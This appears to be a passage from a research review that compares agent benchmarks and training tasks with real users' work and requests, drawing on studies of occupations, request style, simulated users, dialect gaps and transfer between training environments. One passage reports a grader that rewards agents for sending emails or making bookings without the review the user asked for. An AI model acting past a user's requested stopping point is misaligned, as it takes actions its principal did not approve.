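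| What would you have to hand? | The carer's rota, in an email | A paper letter from the clinic | The clinic's phone number |
| What would you leave unsaid? | The carer never works on Thursdays | "The carer" is my sister | I sleep until two |
| What would count as done? | The carer has said yes | My sister has agreed to the day | The clinic has confirmed the interpreter |

Cognitive interviews can also test the grader. The interviewer shows each user two finished attempts. In the first, the agent books Thursday and texts the carer. In the second, it asks which days the carer works and waits for a reply. The draft grader gives the first attempt full marks and the second none. If the users prefer the second, the grader is wrong, even if it scores consistently.

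**Revise the task.** In this example, the curator would make three kinds of change:

- The instruction goes back to something a user might type, such as "Mum's heart appointment has to move, can you sort it out and tell the carer?"
- The environment gains an email with the carer's rota, a clinic with several free slots, a simulated carer who can reply, and a simulated user who can answer questions.
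- The grader no longer requires Thursday. It checks that the carer is free at the new time and has agreed to it, and that the agent kept the old appointment until the clinic confirmed the new one. The agent loses no marks for asking a sensible question. If no slot works, it gets full marks for leaving the appointment alone and telling the user.

The need for an interpreter would go into a separate version of the task, and so would the son's case, in which the agent has to find out that "the carer" is his sister. A single task that combined all three people's circumstances would describe a user who does not exist. Users who want opposite things would also get separate versions. If one wants the agent to book straight away and another wants to approve the date first, each version should include some sign of what that user prefers.

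Three new people go through the revised tasks. The developer also has to run the agent on these tasks, because a task that now matches the need more closely may be too hard to pass the difficulty filter.

Interviewing users about every task would be expensive. Omuya and colleagues paid each veteran $100, so six interviews at that rate would cost $600 before staff time, as much as some finished tasks sell for. One interview could cover several short tasks, and a developer who generates many tasks from a few handmade ones could focus the interviews on the handmade ones. Six interviews could still miss problems. If a problem affects one user in five, there is about a 26% chance that none of the six users would run into it (0.8⁶).

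Interviews like these can help a developer correct a task that misstates a need, but they cannot show how common the need is. If two of the three people want the carer's agreement before the agent books, the developer cannot infer that two-thirds of users do, because the developer chose those people for their differences. The interviews may also miss needs that nobody has proposed. Because they start from a draft about an appointment, someone who would much rather have help appealing against a refused benefit may spend the whole hour talking about the clinic.

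## How agent tasks compare with real work and real requests

Researchers compare large sets of agent tasks with records of what people do for a living and what they ask agents to do, to find out which needs the tasks leave out. Most of these comparisons use published benchmarks because developers rarely release their training tasks.

### Which work the benchmarks cover

Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, examined 72,342 tasks from 43 agent benchmarks. They sorted the tasks using two trees built from O*NET, the US government's database of occupations and the work activities in each. One tree divides 23 job families, such as legal work, into occupations and specific duties. The other divides four broad kinds of activity, such as interacting with others, into 41 skills. They used the language model GPT-5 to assign each task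 to every branch that applied.

GPT-5 read only 10,288 of the tasks. For the larger benchmarks, the researchers sampled tasks in small batches until new ones added little coverage, and most of these benchmarks contributed about 300 tasks each. WorkArena and WebShop together hold 40% of all the tasks, but neither counts for more than SWE-bench, which is far smaller. The results therefore reflect which subjects benchmark builders chose more than how many tasks exist in each.

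Two people checked the mapping on a sample of 90 tasks and agreed with the model about 90% of the time. According to the paper's appendix, however, three graduate students graded 20 tasks from each benchmark and agreed with the model 92–93% of the time. Some disagreements have no right answer, such as whether building a music recommendation system counts as media work or computing. Errors at this rate hardly matter for the largest categories but could noticeably change a share as small as 1%.

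Computing and mathematics dominate the benchmarks, although Wang and colleagues put that job family at only 7.6% of US employment. As expected, benchmarks for software agents leave out physical work such as roofing, but they also leave out a lot of desk work. A model classified each occupation's duties as digital or physical. By its classification, management is 88% digital but has 1.4% of the benchmark examples, architecture and engineering is 71% digital but has 0.7%, and legal work is 70% digital but has 0.3%.

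Together the benchmarks cover 56.5% of the job tree and 85.4% of the skill tree, which would correspond to 13 of the 23 job families and 35 of the 41 skills. Benchmarks with more tasks do not necessarily cover more. GDPval covers 47.8% of the job tree with 220 tasks, while WebShop covers 8.7% with 12,251 shopping tasks.

Benchmarks also concentrate on two skills, getting information and working with computers. Wang and colleagues weight each skill by its importance in each job, and estimate that these two account for 3.1% and 2.4% of employment. Benchmarks include very little interaction with other people, though most jobs involve it.

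A task can also belong to a job family without being much like the job. In the sample, 27.0% of tasks need only one skill. Outside computing, business and office work, few tasks take more than about six steps, so we can learn little from the benchmarks about how agents handle longer tasks in other fields.

Public benchmarks are only a proxy for private training sets. Wang and colleagues call benchmarks a primary driver of agent development, which is plausible. But a laboratory may have bought thousands of legal tasks that outsiders haven't seen, so private training sets may already cover a broader mix of tasks than public benchmarks do.

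### Convenience or intuition?

Wang and colleagues attribute the skew mainly to "methodological convenience". They argue that benchmark builders favour work for which they can easily write an instruction and check the result. A competing explanation is that engineers choose the work they know. Both explanations predict many programming tasks and few legal ones, because engineers understand code and can test it automatically. Adding a lawyer to the team would help if engineers are overlooking legal work, but the lawyer's tasks would still fail the suitability filter if nobody can grade them easily.

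Some curators recommend favouring well-paid work, but this preference does not explain the makeup of the public benchmarks very well. Management is among the most valuable work in the economy, yet the benchmarks include almost none of it.

Software development includes plenty of work that engineers know well but cannot easily grade, so studying it is one way to separate convenience from intuition. *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows* (Slinko, Golubev and Titov, 2026) analysed 4,782 sessions in which developers used an agent inside programming software made by JetBrains, the researchers' employer. A language model sorted the developers' roughly 14,000 messages into 16 types. The researchers applied the same method to SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of difficult software tasks.

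| Type of request | SWE-bench Pro | Developers' messages |
|---|---|---|
| New feature | 54.7% | 18.9% |
| Bug fix | 39.1% | 25.9% |
| Everything else | 6.2% | 55.2% |

"Everything else" includes explaining code, planning a change, reviewing someone's work and running commands. The engineers who build coding benchmarks must know that developers do these things, so ignorance probably isn't why they left them out. Slinko and colleagues point out that it is unclear how to check a planning or code-review step automatically, whereas tests can check a bug fix. That supports the convenience explanation, at least for software.

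The source of the tasks probably matters too. SWE-bench Pro draws on issues from software projects, which people mostly open to report bugs or request features. In less familiar fields, which gradable tasks a curator thinks of may still depend on intuition.

Slinko and colleagues also classified samples from three public collections of coding sessions. The collections differed from the JetBrains sessions and from one another. In one, most messages asked the agent to run something, while another had a larger share of planning. The researchers conclude that no coding benchmark can be realistic for everyone, so benchmark builders should name the users they mean to represent.

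### How people put their requests

Even when a benchmark covers the right kind of work, its instructions may not resemble what users type. *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) compared 718 real coding requests with 1,229 problem statements from SWE-bench Pro and SWE-bench Verified, an older benchmark of Python tasks.

The real requests came from SWE-chat, a public collection of sessions between developers and coding agents. Kim and colleagues took the first request from each of 5,851 sessions and kept the 1,589 that asked for new code or debugging. More than half of these were not in the user's own words. A language model had written 542 of them, mostly plans produced by Claude Code, and software had inserted or wrapped the text of another 273. The researchers removed these and 56 others. A curator who treats everything in the user's half of a log as a user's request could therefore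 end up studying the output of other software.

GPT-5.4 then labelled the kinds of information in each request. Most of the real requests (88%) stated only the problem or the new feature the user wanted, sometimes with additional information such as a link or a date. Only 7% of the benchmark statements were this sparse. The table shows how often bug reports included other details.

| Information in a bug report | Real requests | Benchmark statements |
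|---|---|---|
| What the software should do instead | 5.4% | 73.5% |
| Steps that reproduce the bug | 8.9% | 66.9% |
| Software version and setup | 3.3% | 25.9% |
| Additional information | 26.9% | 47.8% |

Feature requests differed even more. Among the real ones, 8.9% explained why the user wanted the feature, compared with 96.1% in the benchmarks.

Some of this detail comes from the original bug reports, since many projects give people a template to fill in, and some comes from curation. To create SWE-bench Verified, 93 professional developers reviewed 1,699 tasks and removed those with unclear descriptions or unfair tests, leaving 500. SWE-bench Pro adds a list of requirements to each issue, which Kim and colleagues merged with the issue text. They do not estimate how much of the gap comes from curation.

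About 87% of the real requests were casual in style, while 94% of the benchmark statements were formal. The real requests were also shorter, but by less than one might expect, perhaps because some users paste in error messages. They averaged 1,427 characters, while the benchmarks that Kim and colleagues measured averaged between 1,672 and 2,776. In the JetBrains sessions, the average opening message had only about 31 words, so real requests evidently vary a lot from one product to another.

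### What missing details do to an agent

To measure the effect on agents, Kim and colleagues rewrote the statements of 381 benchmark tasks in several versions, keeping the starting code and grading tests the same. Seven models attempted the original statements and a set of rewrites that matched real requests in content and style, with three runs of each.

All seven models did worse on the realistic versions, with success rates falling by 4.0 to 8.0 percentage points, or 6.4 on average. The best model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, fell from 53.9% to 45.9%. The average drop was larger for bug fixes (9.1 points) than for new features (3.7 points). MiMo V2.5 Pro rose from fourth place to second.

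The researchers then used four of the models to test the effects of style and content separately. Rewriting a complete statement in casual language had no consistent effect. Removing the description of how the software should behave lowered success on bug fixes by 8.0 points on average. Removing the additional information, the setup details and the steps to reproduce the bug together lowered it by only 1.8 points. For new features, removing the reason for the request lowered success by 3.4 points on average, though the effect was statistically clear in only one of the four models.

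Some of the drop may come from the experiment's design. If a user does not say what should happen instead, an agent may choose a sensible fix that differs from the one the tests check for. A real user might accept that fix or explain what they meant, but in the experiment the agent could not ask questions and the user could not follow up. Kim and colleagues also did not test the strongest models available at the time, such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, which may be better at working out what a user wants.

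Slinko and colleagues tested what happens when the information arrives gradually. They split each of 700 SWE-bench Pro tasks into up to three messages that together contained all the original requirements, and gave them to four models. The cost roughly doubled, but success did not change consistently. They ran no significance tests, so a small effect is possible. Together, the two experiments suggest that coding agents cope fairly well with late information but less well with missing information, and a benchmark that states each task completely at the start tests neither situation.

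### How a rule about completeness changed the tasks

Kim and colleagues could build their different versions only from tasks that contained every kind of information. This requirement is a kind of suitability filter and, followed by a quality check, it reduced the 1,229 tasks to 381. The researchers then compared the tasks they kept with the ones they left out, which few curators do.

| | Kept (381 tasks) | Left out (848 tasks) |
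|---|---|---|
| Solved by DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53.9% | 63.0% |
| Average number of lines in the correct change | 134 | 94 |

They reasonably take this as evidence that they did not favour easy tasks. But the comparison also shows that a selection rule that did not mention difficulty made the set harder. DeepSeek V4 Pro solved about 60% of the full pool, so the selection alone lowered its score by about 6 points. Rewriting the selected tasks lowered it by 8 points.

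The rule also changed the mix of work. It required five kinds of information in a bug report but only three in a feature request, so the selection kept 23% of the bug fixes (192 of 845) and 49% of the new features (189 of 384). New features went from 31% of the pool to 50% of the final set. They were harder for the models than bug fixes, so this shift probably explains part of the difference in difficulty.

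### Generated questions and students' questions

*Beyond Benchmark Scores* (Kucia and Gawlik, 2026) compares generated questions with real ones for a chatbot that searches a Polish university faculty's web pages. Google's Gemini Notebook, on its default settings, generated 1,851 questions from the pages. In a survey, 89 students contributed 322 questions they had recently needed answered.

| | Generated | Students' own |
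|---|---|---|
| Average length | 15.7 words | 6.8 words |
| Different sources needed | 165 | 53 |
| Questions about class schedules | 8.3% | 27.0% |
| Questions about internships | 9.7% | 2.2% |
| Questions with no single source to check against | 0% | 49% |

The model spread its questions across the website, while the students repeatedly asked about a few practical matters, in phrases as short as "Timetable?". The chatbot's search returned the right source in its top five results for 82–90% of the generated questions but only 53–55% of the students' questions, depending on the search method. A system that always returned the same five popular sources would have scored 54.5% on the students' questions.

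Generating fewer or more questions would not have closed the gap. Kucia and Gawlik repeatedly drew random sets of 165 generated questions, to match the number of student questions they could grade, and the best search method still averaged about 90%.

Kucia and Gawlik could not grade the other 157 student questions by this method, because these were ambiguous or needed live data or personal details. A suitability filter would remove such questions, and more of some kinds than others. They could match every question about the academic calendar to a source, but only 47% of those about class schedules and 30% of those about syllabuses and electives. These are acceptance rates by need, which are seldom published for task pipelines. If we put them into the share formula, calendar questions would rise from 7.5% of the pool to about 15%, while class schedule questions would fall from 27% to 25%.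 Questions about syllabuses and electives would lose about two fifths of their share.

This chatbot only looks things up, so the study doesn't directly cover agents that carry out errands. The students may also have written less in a survey than they would to a chatbot. A developer could tell the generator to write short, practical questions, but someone would first have to know that students ask them.

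### What workers want agents to do

Records of requests leave out things that people would like an agent to do but have never asked for. In Stanford SALT Lab's *Future of Work with AI Agents* survey, 1,500 US workers in 104 occupations rated how much they wanted an agent to automate tasks from their own jobs. They favoured automating 46.1% of the 844 tasks, even after considering that they might lose their jobs or enjoy their work less. Support varied by field, falling to 17.1% of tasks in arts, design and media. The most common reason for wanting automation was to free up time for more valuable work.

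To compare these wishes with investment, the researchers matched companies backed by Y Combinator, a start-up investor, to the same tasks. They found that 41.0% of the matches involved tasks that workers had little desire to automate, and called this a critical mismatch.

That figure is hard to interpret without knowing that workers were not favourable to 53.9% of the tasks. If both figures are based on the same cut-off for low desire, companies choosing tasks at random would have picked unwanted ones more often than these companies did. Investment may therefore lean slightly towards what workers want, while still missing many of the tasks they would gladly hand over. Start-ups are also only a rough guide to what the large laboratories train on.

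The survey also asked how much workers wanted to stay involved. In 47 of the 104 occupations, the most common preference was an equal partnership with the agent. For 47.5% of tasks, workers wanted more human involvement than AI experts thought necessary. A benchmark that gives one instruction and grades only the final result does not measure how well an agent works with people who stay involved.

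### Who uses agents now

The most detailed recent figures come from Anthropic and cover only its own users. In June, Anthropic (2026) reported on a survey of about 9,700 people, linked to records of how they used its Claude models. People in computing and mathematical occupations made up roughly 30% of respondents, similar to their share of usage. By Anthropic's count, these occupations make up 4% of US employment, which is lower than Wang and colleagues' figure, so they are over-represented more than sevenfold among respondents.

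The survey does not represent the general population, or even all Claude users, because Anthropic excluded people with fewer than five sessions. Only 12% of respondents were women. Claude Code's share of sessions was about six percentage points lower for women than for men in similar occupations. A training set based on Claude Code sessions would therefore under-represent women, and occupation alone would not explain the gap.

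Anthropic (2026) reported in March that computing and mathematical tasks made up 35% of conversations on Claude.ai, its website for general users, and that coding was moving from there to Claude Code, its coding agent. According to the trade publication PPC Land, the share of such tasks had fallen by 18% on Claude.ai since August 2025 and risen by 14% on Claude's developer API. Programming may therefore make up an even larger share of agent records than of chat records.

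Comparisons based on occupations leave out personal requests, which make up a large share of AI use. In Anthropic's June figures, about 35% of weekday conversations were personal, rising to nearly 50% at weekends. These figures cover chat and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general computer tasks.

Lee, Cheon and Kim (2026), in *Who Delegates to AI?*, looked for signs that people had made agents part of their routine. They collected about 888,000 skill files, written instructions that tell an agent how to do a particular job, from the code-sharing site GitHub and measured how closely the files' descriptions resembled almost 18,000 job duties in O*NET. Computer programmers ranked first, followed by software testers and management analysts, and oral surgeons ranked last. Programmers' lead is partly a product of the sample, because GitHub's users are mostly technical and the researchers kept only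 files in English. Because the method compares texts, it cannot show how many people in each occupation use the files.

### Why programmers use agents so much

Programmers may use agents heavily because they have a lot of work to delegate, because agents are better at programming than at other things, or both. A usage log does not show which explanation is right. Suppose 100 programmers and 100 carers looking after a relative each have ten jobs a week they would like to delegate, and people keep delegating only the jobs an agent does well. If the agent can do 80% of the programming jobs and 20% of the carers' errands, the log will show 800 programming jobs and 200 errands a week. It would show the same numbers if the agent could do 80% of both but the carers had only 2.5 errands a week each to delegate.

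Training agents on more errands could help a lot of people if agents are bad at them now, but it would help fewer if people have few errands to delegate. A developer who assumes that the log measures demand will add more programming tasks in either case, which could make the agent even better at programming and attract still more programming requests.

Some evidence supports the competence explanation. Lee and colleagues found that their ranking of occupations correlated at 0.56 with a measure of how suitable each occupation's work is for automation through reinforcement learning, but at only 0.26 with actual Claude usage. They argue that people bother to set up an agent only where it can do the job reliably. However, work with clear steps is easier both to train agents on and to write instructions for, so the correlation could arise even if nobody had compared how well agents do different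 jobs.

Managers made up 23% of Anthropic's respondents, but only 4% of sessions involved management tasks, so managers evidently use Claude mostly for other things. Many respondents named judgement and management among the abilities that AI lacks, which suggests that managers don't use Claude for management because it isn't good enough at it. But they may also want to keep that part of the job for themselves, as many workers in the Stanford survey did.

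Agent use can be skewed toward certain tasks even within a single profession, which differences between professions cannot explain. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) describes a November study of how researchers use Claude. Data analysis accounted for 48.1% of their Claude Code sessions, but Anthropic estimated that it took up only 27.6% of their working time. Scientists in an accompanying survey considered coming up with ideas and gathering data more important to their results. Agents may be better at analysis than at those activities, but researchers may also be most willing to delegate analysis.

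Familiarity and access could matter as much as demand or competence. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) describes a company where almost everyone uses agents in their work. By August 2026, interactive agents there worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical employees received so much output from their agents that reading all of it would have taken half their working week. Anthropic's staff are not typical, but these findings make it hard to argue that people outside programming have little to delegate.

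## What happens to agents when the curator, the user or the training domain changes

Usage records cannot show whether agents are better at programming because developers trained them on so many programming tasks. Experiments that change one thing at a time can get closer to an answer. Researchers have varied who prepares a task, who makes the request and which kind of task an agent practises, but they did so in separate studies with different agents.

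### Two experts prepare the same eight tasks

In *WorkWorlds*, Hua and Lian (2026) built a simulated pharmaceutical company from records donated by a real one. Two experts, each with more than ten years in the industry, turned events from the company's history into eight tasks, such as assessing a product's shelf life. Each expert then separately chose 7 to 11 files to give an agent for each task, while the employee whose job it was could see hundreds (775 in half of the tasks).

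Three agents, based on Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol, attempted every task both with an expert's files and with everything the employee could see. Their 192 runs were scored against 72 criteria.

| | Expert's files | Everything the employee could see |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria passed | 76.7% | 68.0% |
| Criteria for which the agent read the necessary evidence | 90.4% | 72.8% |
| Criteria passed once the agent had read that evidence | 82.7% | 84.2% |
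| Files and records read per run | 15.2 | 28.6 |

Agents that found the evidence did about equally well in both conditions, so the extra files mainly made the evidence harder to find. Hua and Lian calculate that the difference in scores would have disappeared if agents had found evidence in the full company as often as in the experts' folders. With only eight tasks, the size of the difference is uncertain (95% interval 1.0 to 15.6 percentage points).

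The experts had in effect done part of the job by choosing the files. An agent trained on tasks prepared like this would get practice at using the right documents but little at finding them. That could matter to someone who needs an agent to find their mother's appointment letter in years of email.

The result was reversed in one task, which the study calls validation defense. Agents found the evidence equally often in both conditions, but their pass rate on the criteria was 13.0 points lower with the experts' files. Hua and Lian suggest that the experts left out related records that would have helped the agents understand the evidence. Scores fell with both experts' selections, so asking a second expert would not have solved the problem. In another task, one expert initially left out a document that all 14 criteria depended on, and only a check before the runs caught the omission.

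Swapping one expert's files for the other's changed a task's score by 6.6 points on average, about a third of the gap between the strongest and weakest agents. This figure overstates the effect of changing the expert, because some of the difference was chance. The experts had chosen exactly the same files for three of the tasks, yet one of these had the largest difference, 13.3 points. In that task, the agents passed 20 of 30 checks in the runs labelled with one expert's name and 24 of 30 in the runs labelled with the other's.

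The experts' choices also overlapped a lot in the other five tasks, where both chose 70–83% of the files that either one chose. However, they were choosing files for an agreed list of tasks. The experiment did not test whether they would have picked the same tasks from a large pool, as curators of training tasks must.

Hua and Lian's results show that a curator's preparation can change how well an agent scores, and that the effect can differ between agents. The experts' files raised Grok 4.6's score by 12.8 points and Claude Opus 5's by only 6.2, which cut Opus's lead from 14.2 points to 7.7. Hua and Lian tested finished agents and did not train any, so their results do not show that agents trained on different experts' tasks would turn out differently.

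### Different people, the same shopping tasks

If carers and programmers ask for different things, an agent's lower success with carers could simply mean that their requests are harder. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, avoided this problem by giving people from different groups the same tasks. Participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria chatted with a customer-service agent based on GPT-4o, an older model. Each person attempted 4 tasks from a set of 18, with written instructions on what to achieve, such as returning an order.

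In the United States, the researchers recruited white speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. They aimed for about 40 people in each age group but found only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English aged 55 or over.

| Age | Standard American English | African American Vernacular English |
|---|---|---|
| 18–34 | 49.2% | 41.0% |
| 35–54 | 52.2% | 39.9% |
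| 55 and over | 52.1% | 33.4% |
| All | 50.6% | 39.4% |

The gap between the two groups remained statistically significant after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Differences between countries were smaller. Among people aged 18–34, success was 46.2% in India, 43.5% in Kenya and 43.7% in Nigeria, and none of these differences was statistically significant. With groups this small, the study could easily have missed a real difference of a few points.

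The agent took the right kind of action with the wrong details in 39.0% of the tasks attempted by speakers of African American Vernacular English, compared with 25.2% for speakers of Standard American English. The agent may have misread users' messages, or users may have given it the wrong details. When the researchers reviewed 45 failed conversations with human users, they attributed 62% of the failures to the user and 24% to the agent, but they did not break these figures down by dialect. An agent could prevent some of the users' mistakes by checking details before acting.

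The participants differed in both race and dialect, so the study cannot separate their effects. It also doesn't connect the gap to the tasks GPT-4o was trained on. It does show that a need can be fully represented in a set of tasks and still be met less often for some of the people who have it.

### When a model plays the user

Developers usually have a language model play the user, because recruiting people for thousands of conversations would be slow and expensive. Seshadri and colleagues found that, on the full set of 115 retail tasks, the same agent succeeded 67.0% of the time when one model played the user and 75.9% when another did. Simulated users were also about twice as likely as real ones to say things like "please" and "thank you" in a given message.

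The researchers then compared the agent's success with simulated users to its success with people at six levels of difficulty. The average difference was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Some of this difference is chance, because the researchers set the difficulty levels from only five simulated runs per task. But both groups were compared with the same simulated scores, so chance in those runs doesn't explain why the difference was larger for speakers of African American Vernacular English.

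Difficulty filters that use a simulated user could have the same weakness. If the agent completes a task nearly every time with a polite, precise simulated user, the filter would discard the task as too easy, even though some real users might still have trouble getting the agent to do it.

In *PersonaCUABench*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) used simulated users to test a wider range of agents. They took 74 web browser tasks, such as comparing products or booking a stay, and had the model GPT-5.6-terra play 44 personas. The model read a persona's profile and the original instruction, rewrote the request as that person might put it, and answered the agent's questions. The agent saw only the conversation. Nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, attempted each version of each task once, making 3,330 runs in total.

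| Who makes the request | Requirements met | Simulated user's satisfaction (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (original instruction) | 68.9% | 4.04 |
| Experts in the field | 50.4% | 3.59 |
| Practical users with a deadline | 44.5% | 3.33 |
| Young adults | 41.4% | 3.42 |
| Older adults | 40.2% | 3.10 |

Every model did worse with every group of personas than with the original instructions, much as Kim and colleagues found for realistic coding requests. The ranking of the models also changed. Gemini 3.8 Flash came second on the original instructions but seventh on the older adults' requests, so a developer who chose it for its score on clear instructions might have chosen badly for those users.

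Li and colleagues looked for the cause in the 1,230 cases where a persona's request scored lower than the original. In 59.9% of them, the agent worked on what the user had asked for but got something wrong. In another 17.1%, it lost points only on requirements the user had never mentioned. This was more common with older personas (22.9% of their losses) than with experts (6.2%). Some of the 1,230 losses would have happened by chance, since each agent attempted each version only once.

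In 11.2% of the cases, the grader marked the agent down for stopping when the user had asked it to stop for a review or leave the last step to them. This accounted for 20.2% of the losses with experts but 3.5% with young adults. A grader like this would do more damage in training than in a test, because it would reward agents for sending the email or making the booking without the approval the user had asked for.

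Giving an agent more information about the user did not solve the problem. When Li and colleagues showed GPT-6 Astra each persona's profile, its score on information tasks fell by 2.7 points overall and by 7.0 points for older adults. Requiring it to ask at least one question before acting did not help either. In the main experiment, only 24% of the agents' questions were about something the user had left out. Training agents to ask more questions may therefore help little unless they also learn which questions to ask.

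The two studies' results differ on age. Real speakers of Standard American English aged 55 and over did as well as younger ones, while the simulated older adults did worst. The simulated older adults were aged 65 to 84, and most had less education and lower incomes than the simulated experts, so the groups aren't equivalent. A model may also exaggerate how an older person would write. Li and colleagues warn against applying the differences they found between personas to real groups.

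### Training in one environment and testing in others

Liu and colleagues changed what an agent had learned, which none of the experiments above did. They trained each copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model with 8 billion parameters, in one of four text-based environments and tested it in the other three. The tasks were finding a product in an online shop, doing household chores, carrying out laboratory experiments, and solving Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing a box across a grid.

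The model could hardly do the laboratory tasks at first, so the researchers had it imitate example runs from the laboratory, the household and the shop. They then trained it by reinforcement learning for 150 steps, three times for each environment. The table's columns show average success rates on the household, shop, puzzle and laboratory tests.

| Trained on | Household | Shop | Puzzle | Laboratory |
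|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 21.9% | 38.3% | 14.1% | 18.0% |
| Household | 82.5% | 30.5% | 9.8% | 10.0% |
| Shop | 17.0% | 67.0% | 9.0% | 13.8% |
| Puzzle | 20.0% | 34.0% | 49.8% | 13.0% |
| Laboratory | 19.8% | 35.8% | 12.0% | 38.2% |

Success rose a lot in the training environment and fell in all 12 other combinations. If groups of users differed in their needs as much as these environments differ, training on one group's tasks could leave the others worse off than no further training.

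Realism did not predict which training did the least harm. The household environment is more realistic than the puzzle and more like the laboratory, but success on laboratory tasks fell to 10.0% after household training and only to 13.0% after puzzle training. Liu and colleagues describe this as stronger generalisation from the puzzle, although puzzle training still lowered laboratory success. Training in the shop lowered it slightly less than either.

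Liu and colleagues think two other features matter more: how much text an agent has to read at each step and how long a plan it has to make. The puzzle's descriptions averaged 3,114 characters, compared with 1,572 for the household's. Four environments are too few to establish a pattern, and the researchers call the comparison indicative. They therefore tested the effect of text length directly by adding irrelevant details to the descriptions during training. For example, a room in the household might contain a monitor showing a page from the shop.

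After training in a cluttered version of the shop, the model succeeded on 25.8% of household tasks, compared with 17.0% without the added clutter, and its combined success in the three other environments was a third higher. Adding clutter to the puzzle or household training improved combined success in the other environments by only 6–7%. These results suggest another drawback of tidying tasks. Hua and Lian's experts removed about 99% of the files in some tasks, and an agent trained on such tasks would have little irrelevant material to learn to ignore.

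The examples used for imitation also affected which skills the model later lost. Training in the shop cut household success by 58% without the imitation stage, but by only 22% with it. The examples did not include the puzzle, and success on it fell by 36% after the imitation stage and shop training, but hardly changed after shop training alone. Leaving a need out of an early training mix may therefore make later training more likely to damage the agent's ability to meet that need.

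### Does a realistic workplace transfer better?

In *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) report a more encouraging result from a single environment. They work for Surge AI, the data supplier that makes the environment. Corecraft simulates customer support at a computer parts shop, with more than 2,500 linked records such as orders, warranties and support tickets. The researchers trained GLM 4.6, a 357-billion-parameter model, for one pass through 1,000 tasks that experts had designed and written rubrics for.

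| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| New tasks in Corecraft | 25.4% | 36.8% |
| BFCL, calling several software tools at once | 91.0% | 95.5% |
| τ²-Bench Retail, customer service | 68.7% | 76.1% |
| Toolathlon, long tasks across 32 applications | 18.8% | 25.6% |

The Toolathlon result is the most interesting because many of the benchmark's tasks, such as grading coursework and managing computer servers, have little to do with customer support. The trained model also became more reliable, solving 17.6% of Toolathlon tasks in all three attempts, up from 9.3%. Mehta and colleagues break down the final scores by type of task but not the starting scores, so it is unclear which types improved most.

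Mehta and colleagues attribute the transfer partly to Corecraft's realism, but their experiment doesn't isolate it, and they leave comparisons with simplified versions to future work. The gains could equally have come from the rubrics, the variety and difficulty of the tasks, or practice at using software tools. Prime Intellect's invented tasks also raised a model's BFCL score, even though one of them rewarded booking a couples massage for a pregnant customer. To isolate realism, researchers would have to train the same model in a realistic and an unrealistic version of the workplace, with equally hard tasks and equally accurate graders in both.

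Their result is also consistent with Liu and colleagues'. GLM 4.6 is more than 40 times as large as the Llama model, and the outside tests all involve using software tools, as Corecraft does. The Llama model had to move between environments with little in common. Whether training on office work helps or harms an agent's performance on family errands may depend on which of these situations is more similar.

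*Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (Yao, Pang and colleagues, 2026) argues that, for agents that work by typing commands, grader quality could matter more than realism or coverage. Its reasoning is that models acquire specific skills mainly in earlier training, while reinforcement learning mostly teaches general habits, such as checking a result before declaring a task finished. On this view, a bad grader teaches bad habits that affect every kind of task.

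Yao and colleagues checked a public collection of about 15,000 synthetic environments and found at least one fault in more than 60% of them. They removed the faulty ones, then any that GPT-5.4 failed on both of its two attempts. Training on the remaining 3,500 or so produced gains that were 106% larger on average on one benchmark, and 30% larger on another, than training on the full collection. They also penalised the agent for repeating itself, so filtering doesn't account for the whole improvement.

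This is good evidence for discarding tasks with broken graders. It is weaker evidence that coverage doesn't matter, because both benchmarks test command-line work, the same kind of work the environments cover. If Yao and colleagues are right about where skills come from, a gap in coverage would do more harm in earlier training than in reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues' results for the puzzle suggest the same.

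### Small hand-picked training sets

A curator who picks tasks one by one has the most influence when the set is small. In *LIMI*, Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained GLM-4.5 to imitate example runs on 78 requests. They collected 60 of these from professional developers and researchers and created the other 18 from changes to software projects. All 78 concern software development or research, two fields that the paper describes as covering most knowledge work. This description overstates their coverage, since few people work in computing.

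The model's score rose from 45.1% to 73.5% on AgencyBench, whose ten tasks are also drawn from software development and research. On seven other measures of coding, scientific computing and customer service, the average gain was only 3.4 points. When the researchers repeated these tests without the command-line software used in training, the model's score on retail customer service fell from 52.6% to 49.1%. The model seems to have learned from the 78 examples mainly what the curators had selected for.

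Xiao and colleagues also trained the same model on three larger public datasets. The comparison shows how much the choice of training data can change what an agent is good at.

| Training data | Examples | AgencyBench | Airline service | Retail service | Data science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 45.1% | 28.0% | 36.8% | 33.6% |
| Xiao and colleagues' selection | 78 | 73.5% | 34.0% | 45.6% | 36.6% |
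| Runs from a coding benchmark | 260 | 29.2% | 38.0% | 39.6% | 38.7% |
| Coding runs | 10,000 | 47.8% | 20.0% | 16.7% | 38.5% |
| Web-browsing runs | 7,610 | 36.7% | 18.0% | 13.2% | 33.9% |

No dataset was best for everything. The model trained on 260 runs did worst on AgencyBench but best on airline service and data science. The two large datasets made the model much worse at customer service, so an airline's or shop's customers would have been better off with the original model.

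Besides selection, however, the datasets differ in size and in who or what produced the example runs. Xiao and colleagues had GPT-5 work through the 78 requests with help from four doctoral students until it succeeded, so their model may have learned from better examples as well as better-chosen requests.

Other researchers disagree about whether small curated sets are better in general. In *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs*, Ye, Tan and colleagues (2026) also got better coding agents from less but higher-quality data. But *A Systematic Evaluation of Trajectory Data Curation for LoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that adding data had an effect of about 12.7%, while choosing examples by quality made no detectable difference with 500 or 1,000 examples and a 3.6% difference with 2,000. Both studies concern coding agents, so neither shows what happens to people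 with other needs.

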